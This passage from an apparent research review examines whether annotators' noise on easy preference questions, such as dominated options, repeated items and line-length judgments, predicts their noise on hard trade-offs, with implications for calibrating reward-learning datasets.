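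The phone plans are the best evidence that trade-offs cause errors. The error rate was around 5% when one plan nearly dominated the other, and about five times higher at the lowest ratios. In every problem, the plans differed in cost by one of only two amounts, so closeness in value can't account for the increase. For the same reason, we can learn little from this experiment about how much the gap in value matters once the ratio is known. For delayed payments and lotteries, adding the gap to the regression barely increased the share of variation in error rates it explained, which stayed at 59% for payments and rose from 45% to 47% for lotteries.

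Some of the errors on phone plans were probably not random. At a ratio of 0.5, the fitted lines give an error rate of 19% and an inconsistency rate of 16.5%. If each answer had an independent 19% chance of being wrong, about 31% of repeated answers would change. People changed their answers only about half that often, so some must have repeated their mistakes. They may have remembered their earlier answer or used the same faulty method twice, such as ignoring one of the fees. A few participants may also have made most of the errors. In each case, a β fitted to the pooled answers would make a typical person's choices look more random than they are.

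With payments and lotteries, differences in taste can also look like noise. No one knows the right answer for each participant, so Shubatt and Yang estimated one set of preferences for everybody and counted choices against it as errors. This inflates the error count, particularly on trade-offs. For example, if half the annotators care 20% more than average about the first attribute and half care 20% less, then in the pair with differences of +3 and −2.5, A is better by 1.1 for the first group and B is better by 0.1 for the second. The pooled answers would split evenly even if nobody made a mistake. The single-attribute pair would not show this disagreement, because A is better for everyone.

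Shubatt and Yang therefore repeated the analysis with a separate discount rate for each person. This lowered the fitted error rate on payments, in the limit as the ratio approaches zero, from 55% to 40%. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because each person's rate was fitted to the same 50 choices used to measure their errors. But the ratio still predicted errors, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

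Hard comparisons can also make people appear to have preferences they don't have. People usually prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, but put a higher price on the second. Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that the long shot is hard to compare with a sum of money, so people who are unsure of its value choose prices closer to the middle of the list they are offered. They tested this with 151 participants, some of whom valued similar lotteries by giving an equivalent chance of winning $24 instead of a price. Long shots are easier to compare with a chance of winning $24, and these participants valued the low-risk lotteries more highly, in line with the direct choices.

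### Lotteries with a known best answer

In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) looked for the features of a lottery choice that best predict errors, rather than starting from a formula. To identify errors, they asked 1,148 people which of two or more lotteries would pay the most on average if a computer ran each one 100,000 times. Participants could win $10 for a correct answer, regardless of what the lotteries paid. The average error rate across the 2,220 problems was 27%.

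The best predictor was what they call excess dissimilarity, which is the dissimilarity between two options minus the gap in their average values. Dissimilarity is the average size of the difference between the options' outcomes, with each option's outcomes ordered from worst to best. Suppose one option pays $20 or nothing with equal probability, and the other pays $9 for certain. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so the gap is $1. It pays $9 less than the sure payment in the worse half of cases and $11 more in the better half, so the dissimilarity is $10 and the excess is $9. If the gamble is replaced with $10 for certain, the gap is still $1 but the excess is zero. Shubatt and Yang's ratio for lotteries instead divides the gap by the dissimilarity, which gives 0.1 for the gamble and 1 for the two sure payments, if people are risk-neutral.

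Enke and Shubatt built an index of complexity from excess dissimilarity and other features, including the size of the payouts, the number of possible outcomes and the gap itself. In the regression behind the index, doubling the excess dissimilarity raised the error rate by 3.6 percentage points, and having no dominated option raised it by 6.8 points.

They then applied the index to ordinary choices, in which people pick the lottery they want. The data came from an earlier study of 10,423 problems and 11,681 people, and from 250 new participants who faced 500 problems. The index had a correlation of 0.56 with how often people changed their answers, so it explained 31% of the variation. Inconsistency was at least 35 percentage points higher on very complex problems than on very simple ones.

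Enke and Shubatt used prospect theory, a standard model of how people value risky options, to estimate how close each choice was to indifference. Their index explained between 1.8 and 12.4 times as much of the variation in inconsistency and other signs of error as this estimate did.

This comparison probably understates the effect of closeness. The index includes the difference in average payout, which is itself a measure of closeness, although it has only a small weight. The estimated gap also comes from a model fitted to many people and will be wrong for anyone with different attitudes to risk, whereas the researchers can calculate the features in the index exactly. But the comparison is still evidence against attributing all errors to small gaps.

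Enke and Shubatt also estimated β(x) directly. They knew the gap on every problem in the average-payout task, so they divided the log-odds of a right answer by the gap for each problem, then predicted the result from the lotteries' features. Letting β vary with this prediction improved a standard logit model's fit to ordinary choices by 14%, more than all the additions of prospect theory combined. A model with constant noise predicted too many errors on simple problems and too few on complex ones.

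This procedure is a form of calibration, since it uses questions with known answers to predict noise on questions without them. Unlike in ordinary calibration, the known answers are as hard to find as the unknown ones. The procedure assumes that whatever makes it hard to work out the average payout also makes it hard to work out which lottery one prefers. This assumption is indirectly supported by the new choice experiment, where the index predicted how unsure participants said they were about which lottery they preferred.

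Ignoring this variation in β can also distort the inferred tastes. Enke and Shubatt describe a risk-neutral person choosing between a gamble and a sure payment slightly smaller than the gamble's average payoff. As the gamble's outcomes spread out, the choice gets harder and the person picks the gamble less often, closer to half the time, so they appear to dislike risk. If the sure payment is slightly larger than the average payoff, the same noise makes them pick the gamble more often, and they appear to like risk.

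### Complexity in choice surveys

Researchers who study consumer choice let noise depend on complexity well before these experiments. Their surveys show people several products or services, described by a list of attributes, and ask which they would choose. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, later a journal article, made β a function of how unpredictable the choice is:

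β = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²).

H is the entropy of the choice probabilities, which is zero if one option is certain to be chosen and highest if all are equally likely. The squared term lets noise rise with complexity and then fall again. The researchers expected noise to be low when the best option was obvious or when all the options were nearly equal, and to peak in between.

They tested this on ten datasets with between 567 and 13,955 choices each, on subjects including yogurt, couriers, campsites and moose hunting. They rejected a constant β in eight of the ten. Four of these showed the expected peak in noise, but in the other four noise fell steadily as the choice became less predictable. In the orange juice data, which had a peak, the fitted β fell to 42% of its value for a completely predictable choice at an entropy of 0.54. It then rose to 1.8 times that value at an entropy of 1.25, close to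 the maximum for four options.

Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder when a choice is difficult, or that errors shrink as options become more alike. Lapses could produce a similar pattern without any change in β. If an annotator has β = 1 and a lapse rate of 4%, a model without lapses will estimate β at 0.48 from comparisons with a gap of 8 and at 0.96 from comparisons with a gap of 0.5. Noise then seems to fall as the options get closer, though only the share of errors caused by lapses has changed. Swait and Adamowicz's model also assumes that everyone has the same tastes, and they warn that it may attribute some taste differences to noise.

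With two options, entropy depends only on the size of the gap between them. At a gap of 0.5 on the model's scale, entropy is 0.66 whether the options differ on one attribute or one option is better by 3 on one attribute and worse by 2.5 on another. Entropy can therefore be used to test whether noise changes as options get closer, but not to distinguish close comparisons from complicated ones. All ten datasets had at least three options per choice, so they don't show how well the model works for pairs.

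### Comparisons without a list of attributes

Calculating either the ratio or excess dissimilarity requires a list of how the options differ, in units that can be added together. Phone plans and lotteries come with such a list. Essays do not, and robot trajectories have one only if a designer has already chosen features such as speed and distance from obstacles, which may not be the features the annotator notices. Researchers who simulate annotators on robot tasks can avoid the problem by choosing the noise function themselves.

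The list of attributes also depends on the person choosing. Suppose one shop charges £4 less for a book but £3 more for delivery. Someone who treats the price and the delivery fee as separate attributes faces a trade-off with a ratio of 1/7. If they automatically add the two, they see a total £1 lower, and the ratio is 1. Shubatt and Yang discuss this kind of example and define an attribute as any dimension on which a person can compare options without difficulty. The same question can therefore be an easy calibration question for one annotator and a hard trade-off for another.

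Choices can reveal which features a person combines, but only with answers to many trade-off questions. A designer who has those answers and knows the values of the options could measure noise on trade-offs directly. For essays, a designer could ask people to score each one for accuracy, clarity and style, then calculate a ratio from the scores. But errors in the scores would tend to make identical essays look different, which would distort the ratio.

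Researchers can ask annotators how sure they are without having a list of attributes. In Enke and Shubatt's average-payout task, participants estimated the chance that they had chosen wrongly. The average estimate for each problem correlated with the actual error rate at 0.49, so people had some sense of which problems were harder. But they estimated their chance of error at 18% on average, when it was 27%.

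## Experiments that compare noise on easy and hard choices

The most direct test of whether the noise level carries over is to ask people both kinds of question, fit β to each kind separately and compare the estimates. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus came close to this with a survey about driving routes in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data* (2017). They were studying how questions with a dominated option distort transport surveys, but their data also show how well answers to such questions predict answers to trade-offs.

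### Route choices with and without a dominated option

Bliemer and colleagues wrote four sets of eight questions. Each question offered two routes, which took 10, 15, 20 or 25 minutes and cost between 1 and 4 Australian dollars. One route dominated the other in all eight questions in the first set, five in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth. Each of 360 people answered two of the sets, making 5,760 choices, or 1,440 per set.

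To design the questions, the researchers assumed that a minute was worth 0.2 and a dollar 1.2, with β = 1. In one question both routes took 15 minutes, but one cost $2 and the other $3. The $1 difference is worth 1.2, so the logistic rule predicts that 77% of people will take the cheaper route. 98.9% did, which would require a β of 3.7. The assumed values were guesses, but good ones for trade-offs. When the researchers later fitted a standard logit model to the set without dominated options, they got 1.17 per dollar, which predicts 76% for this question.

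People chose a dominated option 75 times, which is 1.3% of all choices. The error rate was 2.8% on the roughly 2,700 choices that included a dominated option.

| Questions with a dominated option | Fitted value of a minute | Fitted value of a dollar | Errors on dominated-option questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.385 | 2.66 | 1.5% |
| 63% | 0.256 | 1.51 | 3.9% |
| 25% | 0.183 | 1.18 | 5.3% |
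| 0% | 0.143 | 1.17 | – |

Each fitted value is the product of β and how much people care about a minute or a dollar. If they cared equally in all four sets, β was between 2.3 and 2.7 times as high on the set made up entirely of dominated-option questions as on the set of trade-offs. (The two figures differ because the first comes from the dollar values and the second from the minutes.)

This ratio is probably too low, because many of the errors on dominated options look like lapses. In the first set, three questions had gaps of 1.0 to 1.2 on the researchers' assumed scale, and four had gaps of 3.4 to 4.2. The error rate was about 1.3% in both groups. Under the logistic rule, an annotator who errs 1.3% of the time at the narrower gaps should err less than once in a million choices at the wider ones. A constant rate of random answers explains the pattern much better. Fitting a model without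 lapses therefore underestimates β on easy questions.

The errors were also unevenly spread across people. Of the 51 people who chose a dominated option, 40 did so only once, mostly near the end of the survey. The other 11 made 35 of the 75 errors, and one of them made seven.

We can use the values fitted to the dominated-option set to predict the answers to the trade-offs, as a designer would with calibration questions:

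| Quicker route | Slower route | Price of the time saved | Chose quicker | Predicted from dominated-option set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min, $3 | 25 min, $2 | $4 an hour | 63% | 96% |
| 15 min, $3 | 25 min, $2 | $6 an hour | 58% | 77% |
| 10 min, $3 | 25 min, $1 | $8 an hour | 50% | 61% |
| 10 min, $4 | 25 min, $2 | $8 an hour | 48% | 61% |
| 10 min, $4 | 20 min, $1 | $18 an hour | 21% | 2% |
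| 15 min, $4 | 20 min, $2 | $24 an hour | 6% | 3% |
| 15 min, $3 | 20 min, $1 | $24 an hour | 11% | 3% |
| 15 min, $4 | 20 min, $1 | $36 an hour | 4% | 0.2% |

In all eight questions, people split more evenly than predicted. The prediction is furthest off in the first row, where the easy questions predict near-unanimity but more than a third of people disagreed with the majority. So the noise level that fits the dominated-option answers does not fit the pooled answers to trade-offs.

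### The regret-scaled logit

Bliemer and colleagues also proposed a model in which β rises as a comparison gets closer to having a dominated option. They start from the regret of choosing an option, which is the total amount by which it is worse than the other option, counting only the attributes on which it is worse. Take the choice between 10 minutes for $4 and 20 minutes for $1, with the assumed values. Someone who takes the quicker route pays $3 more, a regret of 3.6. Someone who takes the cheaper route loses 10 minutes, a regret of 2.0. The model divides the smaller regret by the average of the two:

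M = 2.0 / 2.8 = 0.71.

M is 0 when one option dominates, because choosing that option involves no regret, and 1 when the two regrets are equal. The noise parameter is then

β(x) = M^(−g),

where the exponent g sets how strongly noise depends on the trade-off. If g = 0, β is the same for every question. With two options, M is exactly 1 minus the ratio r in Shubatt and Yang's model. The difference is that the regret-scaled logit multiplies β(x) by the gap, so the size of the gap still matters, whereas Shubatt and Yang's accuracy depends on r alone.

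If M were exactly 0, β would be infinite. Bliemer and colleagues avoid this by using a smooth approximation to the regret formula, which keeps M slightly above 0. The value of β on dominated-option questions therefore depends partly on how closely the approximation matches the formula.

The researchers first tried the model on simulated answers to the set in which 25% of questions had a dominated option. The fitted β was 4.9 on those questions and between 1.0 and 1.1 on the rest. The simulation shows that the model can reproduce error-free answers on some questions and noisy answers on others. It is not evidence about people, because the researchers had programmed the simulated respondents never to choose a dominated option.

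With the real answers, the difference was much smaller. In a fit to all four sets together, β was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as high on dominated-option questions (1.37 to 1.50) as on trade-offs (1.06 to 1.08). The estimate of g was small but clearly above zero, at 0.055 with a standard error of 0.013.

Bliemer and colleagues then removed all 51 people who had ever chosen a dominated option, one person in seven, and fitted the model again. β rose to between 11 and 27 on dominated-option questions and was between 1.37 and 1.50 on trade-offs. (The paper also prints 1.37 to 1.50 for dominated-option questions in the full data, so one of the two may be a misprint.) The ratio of β on dominated-option questions to β on trade-offs thus rose from about 1.4 to at least 7. Nobody left in the data had made an error on a dominated-option question, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on β. The model has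 no lapse rate, so a few careless answers can lower the estimate of β for every easy question.

Fitting the four sets separately also gives different values of g. In the two sets with the most dominated options, g was slightly negative, which would mean that people are noisier when one option dominates. Bliemer and colleagues attribute this to the careless answers too. In the set without dominated options, g was 0.67, and β varied by 46% between the most and least balanced trade-offs. This is some evidence that noise differs among trade-offs as well as between trade-offs and dominated options.

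### Dominance tests in health surveys

Surveys about medical treatments often include one question with a dominated option to check that people are paying attention, and many researchers exclude anyone who fails it. Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, used these tests to predict in the opposite direction, from hard questions to easy ones. They used the logit model fitted by each survey's researchers to predict how many people would choose the dominated option, then compared this with how many did.

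They found 112 suitable surveys published in 2015, 28 of which included such a test. Half of the authors they contacted sent the necessary data, which gave them 15 sets of options. In two sets, significantly more people failed the test than the model predicted, and in seven, fewer did. Five sets showed no significant difference, and one had no observed failure rate.

If the noise level carried over, the predictions should have been right on average. Excess failures were rare, but in half of the 14 comparisons people chose the dominated option less often than their other answers imply. In a survey of diabetes patients, for example, the model predicted that 25.8% would choose the dominated option, and 4.3% did. Dividing the log-odds of the observed success rate by those of the predicted rate gives a β about 2.9 times as high on the test question as on the rest of the survey. In three other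 surveys with fewer failures than predicted, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1.3.

Some of the shortfalls mean very little. One survey's estimates were so imprecise that its model predicted a failure rate of 49%, close to chance. In another, the predicted failure rate ranged from 0% to 18% depending on which test question people saw, and Tervonen and colleagues compared the overall failure rate of 9.8% with the 18%.

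The two excesses are also small. In a vaccine survey, three out of 449 people failed when the model predicted at most 0.1%, and in a cancer survey, nine out of 155 failed when it predicted about five. Lapses would explain the vaccine result, because even a tiny share of careless answers will exceed a prediction of almost no errors. Tervonen and colleagues also suspect inattention in the vaccine survey, since people's other answers were consistent.

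### Taste differences

The main objection to both comparisons is that pooled answers to trade-offs, unlike answers to dominated-option questions, mix noise with differences in taste. Everyone who dislikes delays and costs will take a route that is both quicker and cheaper, but people who value their time differently will disagree when the quicker route costs more. A model that assumes shared tastes will therefore fit a lower β to trade-offs. Bliemer and colleagues give this as the first of two reasons to expect a higher β when one option dominates, the second being that such questions are easier.

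People who make no errors could have produced the route answers in the table of trade-offs. If each person puts a fixed value on an hour and takes the quicker route whenever it costs less than that per hour saved, the share taking it should fall as the price rises. The share does fall with every increase in price, from 63% at $4 an hour to about half at $8, 21% at $18, 6% and 11% at $24, and 4% at $36. On this reading, half of the participants valued an hour at more than about $8, and a fifth at more than $18.

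The standard logit model, which assumes a single β and shared tastes, fits this pattern less well. When fitted to the same eight questions, it predicts that 11% of people will pay $18 an hour and 16% will pay $24, because the total gap is smaller in the $24 questions. In fact, more people were willing to pay $18 than $24.

People may still have made errors, because noise that depends on the trade-off would produce the same order. With only two attributes, Shubatt and Yang's ratio depends only on the price of the time saved, so their model also predicts that the share taking the quicker route will fall steadily as the price rises, even if everybody has the same tastes. Pooled answers to these questions therefore cannot show whether the pattern comes from different tastes or from noise.

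Each person's own answers could help separate noise from differences in taste. Someone who values an hour at $10 should take the quicker route in the first four rows of the table and the slower route in the last four. If they also take the quicker route at $24, they have made an error or changed their mind. Bliemer and colleagues report only pooled shares for these questions, and all of their models assume that everyone has the same tastes.

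Taste differences probably don't explain all of the fall in β, because trade-offs also raised the error rate in Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment, where the right answer was the same for everyone. But the route and health surveys cannot show how much of the fall comes from noise rather than disagreement. The distinction matters in reward learning because collecting more answers averages out noise but not disagreement.

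### Line lengths

When the right answer is objective and there is no trade-off, a choice is hard only because the options are close. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) asked 119 people to choose the longer of two lines, 120 times each, and paid them more for choosing longer lines. The screen showed one line at a time, but people could switch between them as often as they liked. The lines were between 120 and 320 pixels long and differed by 1 to 40 pixels.

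Duffy and Smith report accuracy for every pair of lines, so we can use accuracy on the easy pairs to predict accuracy on the hard ones. For the predictions below, we took the log-odds of a right answer when the lines differ by 30 pixels and scaled them down in proportion to the difference, as the logistic rule requires.

| Longer line | Accuracy at 30 pixels | Predicted at 10 | Observed at 10 | Predicted at 5 | Observed at 5 |
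|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 pixels | 99.6% | 86% | 89% | 71% | 76% |
| 240 pixels | 99.2% | 83% | 79% | 69% | 69% |
| 320 pixels | 95.8% | 74% | 78% | 63% | 69% |

All six predictions are within seven percentage points of the observed accuracy, whereas the route predictions missed by up to 33 points. The noise level therefore roughly carries over here. Five of the six predictions are slightly too low, as lapses would make them. Differences between people would have a similar effect, because the least accurate participants make most of the errors on easy pairs. The estimates from the easy pairs are also imprecise, because they rest on one to ten errors in 238 answers.

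The prediction is less accurate when β is fitted on lines of one length and used for lines of another. At the same difference in pixels, people were less accurate with longer lines. At a difference of 30 pixels, the β that fits the 160-pixel line is 1.75 times the one that fits the 320-pixel line. A designer who used the β from the short lines would predict 86% accuracy on the long ones at a difference of 10 pixels, but the actual accuracy was 78%.

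But much of this change comes from measuring the gap in the wrong units. A difference of 30 pixels is a larger proportion of a short line than of a long one, and psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people tend to judge differences in proportion to overall size. If we measure the gap as a difference in the logarithm of length, the highest of the three values of β is only about 1.4 times the lowest. Duffy and Smith's models also fitted better with logarithms than with pixels. The same problem arises with preference questions, where value can't be measured directly as length can. If a reward model uses a scale of value that differs from people's own, β will seem to change between comparisons even when people are equally steady on all of them.

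Some of the remaining errors were also systematic, because many participants favoured the left or the right line. Allowing each person their own side bias improved the fit of Duffy and Smith's model about five times as much as allowing each person their own β, as measured by the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. Easy questions barely reveal this bias. Suppose a person has β = 0.15 per pixel, and their log-odds of choosing the left line are higher by 1 than the difference in length alone would give. At a difference of 30 pixels, they are right almost every time. At 5 pixels, they are right 85% of the time when the longer line is on the left but only 44% when it is on the right.

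The experiment also tests the shape of the curve, which matters because predictions from wide gaps to narrow ones depend on it. The logistic rule fitted clearly better than a model with normally distributed errors when everybody shared one β, but the two fitted almost equally well once each person had their own β and side bias. This suggests that some of the logistic rule's advantage came from pooling people with different levels of noise.

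Doubling the pay made people switch between the lines more often and take slightly longer, but it did not make them more accurate. The errors seem to come mostly from the limits of perception and memory, not from low effort. This makes noise on easy pairs more likely to predict noise on hard ones, because people's limits probably change less from one pair to the next than their effort does. Judging lines is probably more like comparing the clarity of two explanations than like comparing printed prices, because small differences are hard to see.

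### Fatigue and the range of recent options

Comparing easy and hard questions fairly also requires asking them under the same conditions, because several experiments suggest that a person's noise changes during a session. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, estimated a separate β for each question in a travel survey and found that it fell as people worked through the list. The survey opened with a dominated option, and Bliemer and colleagues report that β was much higher on that question than on the others. Part of the difference may be because people were fresh when they answered it. For the same reason, calibration questions at the start of a session could make annotators look steadier than they are later.

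Bradley and Daly found a larger change in another survey, in which about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm each ranked nine versions of a bus service, in three separate exercises. They treated each ranking as a series of choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on down to a choice between the last two. In the final choice, β was 19% to 24% of its value in the first. When they simulated rankings with constant noise, β did not fall, so splitting up the rankings does not by itself explain the result. They suggest that people order their favourites more carefully than the options they like least. But all the simulated commuters had the same tastes, so the simulation does not rule out that differences in taste caused part of the fall.

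The options that people have recently seen may also matter. Woodford (2022) explains why in a lecture on efficient coding in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*. The brain can keep only a limited number of values distinct, so when values vary more widely, it represents any two given values as closer together, and people confuse them more often. He illustrates this with recordings from monkeys choosing between drinks. The cells that respond to the amount of juice on offer fired less for a given amount when other offers in the session were larger.

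In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2022) tested the theory on people. In one task, participants had to say quickly whether a number was above or below 65. They made more mistakes on numbers close to 65 when the numbers came from a wider range. In another task, 150 people each made 600 choices between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. The larger payment varied between $8 and $32 in one half of the session and between $16 and $24 in the other, and the sure payment varied in proportion. Thirty of the choices were identical in both halves. People's answers to these depended less on the amounts in the half with the wider range.

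Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the data and reproduced this result. In the first 300 choices, the wider range made people about 26% less sensitive to the larger payment and 20% less sensitive to the sure one. But Hertel and colleagues dispute the explanation that people were learning the range, because the effect should then have grown over the session, and it did not. The effect also stopped being statistically significant once they allowed for the amounts in the previous question. They conclude that people were reacting to what they had just seen. In a second experiment by Frydman and Jin, which made high or low payments more common, they found that people were less sensitive to the common values, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

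Either explanation is a problem for calibration, because easy questions usually have wide gaps and a batch of them will tend to cover a wide range of values. If people become less sensitive in such a batch, the estimated β will be too low for a batch of close comparisons. This bias is opposite to the effect of trade-offs and probably smaller. If an annotator's β fell from 1 to 0.75, their accuracy at a gap of 0.5 would fall from 62% to 59%.

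The two explanations have different implications for where to put the calibration questions. If annotators adapt slowly to the range, a separate block of easy questions measures their noise under conditions that do not apply to the rest of the work, so mixing the questions in would help. If annotators react mainly to the previous question, mixing puts each easy question in a realistic context but may also make annotators noisier on the close comparison that follows.

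## Whether easy questions identify the noisier annotators

Designers who only have to decide which annotators to keep need a ranking, not a value for β. Some survey researchers already use easy questions to get one. Among the health surveys with a dominance test that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed, the share of people who chose the dominated option ranged from 0% to 21%. In 46% of these surveys, the researchers excluded participants because of the test.

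### Models with one ability per person

Whether the ranking carries over depends partly on how many numbers it takes to describe an annotator. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many exams, usually uses one. Its two-parameter model is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The simpler Rasch model, which *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) describes, has no a and uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. As long as a is positive, the person with the higher θ is more likely to be right on every question, so the ranking on easy questions is also the ranking on hard ones.

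Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adapted this idea to images labeled by online workers, where nobody knows the true labels. Their model, GLAD, multiplies ability by ease:

P(correct) = σ(ability × ease).

This is the logistic choice rule again, with β as the ability and the gap Δ as the ease. It also preserves the ranking of annotators, because higher ability raises accuracy on every image.

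In GLAD, everybody's accuracy approaches 50% as a question gets harder, which suits choices between two options of nearly equal value. In the two-parameter model, accuracy can fall well below 50%. With a = 1, a person whose ability is 2 below the question's difficulty is right only 12% of the time. This model suits questions that mislead people, such as a choice between a fluent false reply and a clumsy true one.

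GLAD starts with rough guesses of each annotator's ability and each image's ease, and uses them to estimate how probable each label is. It then adjusts the abilities and ease to fit those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. A designer who has calibration questions can fix the labels of those questions in advance, which helps to estimate everything else.

Whitehill and colleagues tried GLAD on 160 photographs that 20 online workers had sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles, a distinction hard even for trained coders. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. Weighting workers differently evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't show that one ability per worker is enough, because a majority vote ignores ability. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images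 in datasets, adapts GLAD to estimate annotators' skill and the difficulty of each image together.

A further problem with applying GLAD to preferences is that it infers the right answers from the votes, so it gives a negative ability to anyone who reliably disagrees with the majority. Whitehill and colleagues attribute negative ability to malice or a consistent misunderstanding, but among preference annotators it could also reflect a taste for short replies when most people like long ones. Such annotators would do as well as anyone on calibration questions, where tastes agree, but would score lowest on comparisons that involve trade-offs.

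### How well easy questions reveal the ranking

Even if one ability does describe each annotator, a short test may not reveal who is better. Take two people with β = 2 and β = 1 who never lapse, and give each of them 50 questions:

| Gap | Accuracy, β = 2 | Accuracy, β = 1 | Better annotator scores higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.97% | 98% | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 86% | 4% |

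With questions at a gap of 4, the test almost never ranks the two annotators in the wrong order, but 40% of the time it can't rank them, usually because both have perfect scores. Questions at a gap of 2 separate them much more reliably.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which all 50 labelers were right about every easy image. On hard images, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Accuracy on easy images therefore could not have distinguished the two groups, however many images were used.

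Including easy images can make labelers look more alike than they are on hard ones. An older method by Dawid and Skene ignores image difficulty when it rates labelers. Half of the simulated images were easy, so the good labelers' overall accuracy was 97.5% and the bad ones' was 77%. The ideal weight for a vote is the log-odds that it is right. Based on overall accuracy, a good labeler would get about three times the weight of a bad one, but on the hard images alone it should be about eighteen times.

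In the simulation, the older method mislabeled 8.4% of the images, GLAD 4.5% and a majority vote 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then almost never be wrong. The reported errors make more sense if there were 25 bad labelers for each good one.)

### The careless expert and the careful novice

Once annotators can differ in both β and their lapse rate, two of them can swap places. Suppose an expert has β = 3 but answers 10% of questions at random, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. A novice has β = 1.5 and never lapses. Their error rates are:

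| Gap | Careless expert | Careful novice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% |

The novice is more accurate than the expert at gaps above about 1.9 and less accurate at smaller gaps. On 50 questions at a gap of 4, the novice would get the higher score about 90% of the time. A designer who rejects anyone with two or more errors on these questions would reject the expert 72% of the time and the novice less than 1% of the time. Rejecting the expert would remove the more useful annotator, because at a gap of 0.5 one of the expert's answers gives about twice as much information about the gap as one of the novice's.

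Adding hard questions doesn't solve this if the model still gives each person only one ability. Suppose the designer asks equal numbers of questions at gaps of 4 and 0.5, knows the gaps, and fits a single β to each person. The novice's estimate will be about 1.5, which is correct. The expert's will be about 0.9, because lapses at the wide gap lower it. So the designer still ranks the novice first, even though the expert does better on half of the questions.

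Very easy questions rank annotators mainly by how often they lapse. That ranking will also hold on hard questions if careful annotators tend to have a higher β, as they might if carefulness and β both come from caring about the work. It could reverse if the most knowledgeable annotators are also the most hurried. Item response theory can't settle which case is more common, because a model with one ability per person rules out the second by assumption.

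### Dominated and repeated questions as screening tests

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, measured how well the usual screening questions identify bad respondents. They reviewed recent choice surveys from health, marketing, transport and environmental research and found that the two most common tests were a question with a dominated option and a question asked twice. They then included both tests in four new data collections. Sensitivity is the share of bad respondents a test catches, and specificity is the share of good respondents it lets through.

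They compared these tests with a statistic called root likelihood, which needs no extra questions. A choice model assigns a probability to each of a person's answers, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 for four answers give a score of 0.74. A model that does no better than chance on two-option questions would score 0.5.

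In all but one scenario, the dominated and repeated questions performed considerably worse than root likelihood. Jonker and colleagues say these questions are unreliable and reduce statistical power. The questions' performance depended on the number of options per question, the number of tests in the survey and the kind of bad answering the researchers wanted to detect.

Someone who clicks at random will pass a two-option question with one clearly better option half the time, so one such question catches only half of the random clickers and two catch three quarters. Someone who always picks the option on the left will pass any question repeated with the options in the same order. Repeated questions can also fail good annotators when the options are close. With β = 3 and a gap of 0.5, a person who never lapses will give two different answers about 30% of the time. *The Internal Validity of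 Discrete Choice Experiment Data* reports results that researchers contributed from 55 datasets, in which the stability test, which checks whether people repeat their answers, had the highest failure rate.

Root likelihood has an advantage in predicting noise on hard questions, because it uses people's answers to the trade-offs themselves. But it can penalise a careless expert heavily. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of twelve answers, the score is 0.8. If one of those answers is instead a slip that the model gave a probability of 0.01, the score falls to 0.56. Unusual tastes also lower the score if the model doesn't allow for them.

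The comparison may also favour root likelihood somewhat, because Jonker and colleagues' benchmark was also a choice model. They tested how well screening questions catch bad respondents, and a test could do that well yet be useless for ranking attentive people by their noise on hard comparisons.

### Reasons for failing an easy question

People sometimes fail these tests for reasons other than noise. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) gave 201 people a health survey with twelve ordinary choices and two test questions, and asked those who failed a test to explain their answers. Of the 34 who failed, between 38% and 42% gave reasons other than ignoring information or using a simplifying rule. MacDonald and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a failure as an unexpected answer and investigate it.

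They also used latent class analysis, which groups people by their patterns of answers, to find people who seemed to choose by one attribute alone. A person had to follow one attribute on eight to ten of the choices, depending on the attribute, to have a 50% chance of belonging to such a group. Separating these people changed the estimated importance of two attributes for everyone else.

Someone who looks only at price will never choose a dominated option that costs more, and will give the same answer when a question is repeated. A test made up of easy questions can therefore rank this person among the best annotators. They will answer trade-off questions just as consistently, but a designer can't tell from that consistency whether they care only about price or are skipping the other information to save effort.

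Conversely, thoughtful people can fail an easy question because of their beliefs about the options. *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (Healthcare Economist, 2026) describes a study by Genie and colleagues that offered people a medical device or no treatment. According to the question, the device had no benefit and carried a risk of complications or death, yet 54% chose it. The researchers then told 170 of those who had chosen a device that it offered no improvement and added risk, and 71% of them still chose one.

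Random errors would not persist so often after a correction. The blog suggests that these people expected devices to help in ways the survey didn't list. If so, they had a stable preference for treatment, and excluding them would remove the people who felt most strongly about it. A preference dataset could have the same problem if annotators judge a reply partly by something the designers left out, such as whether it sounds like a doctor.

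### The stability of workers' quality

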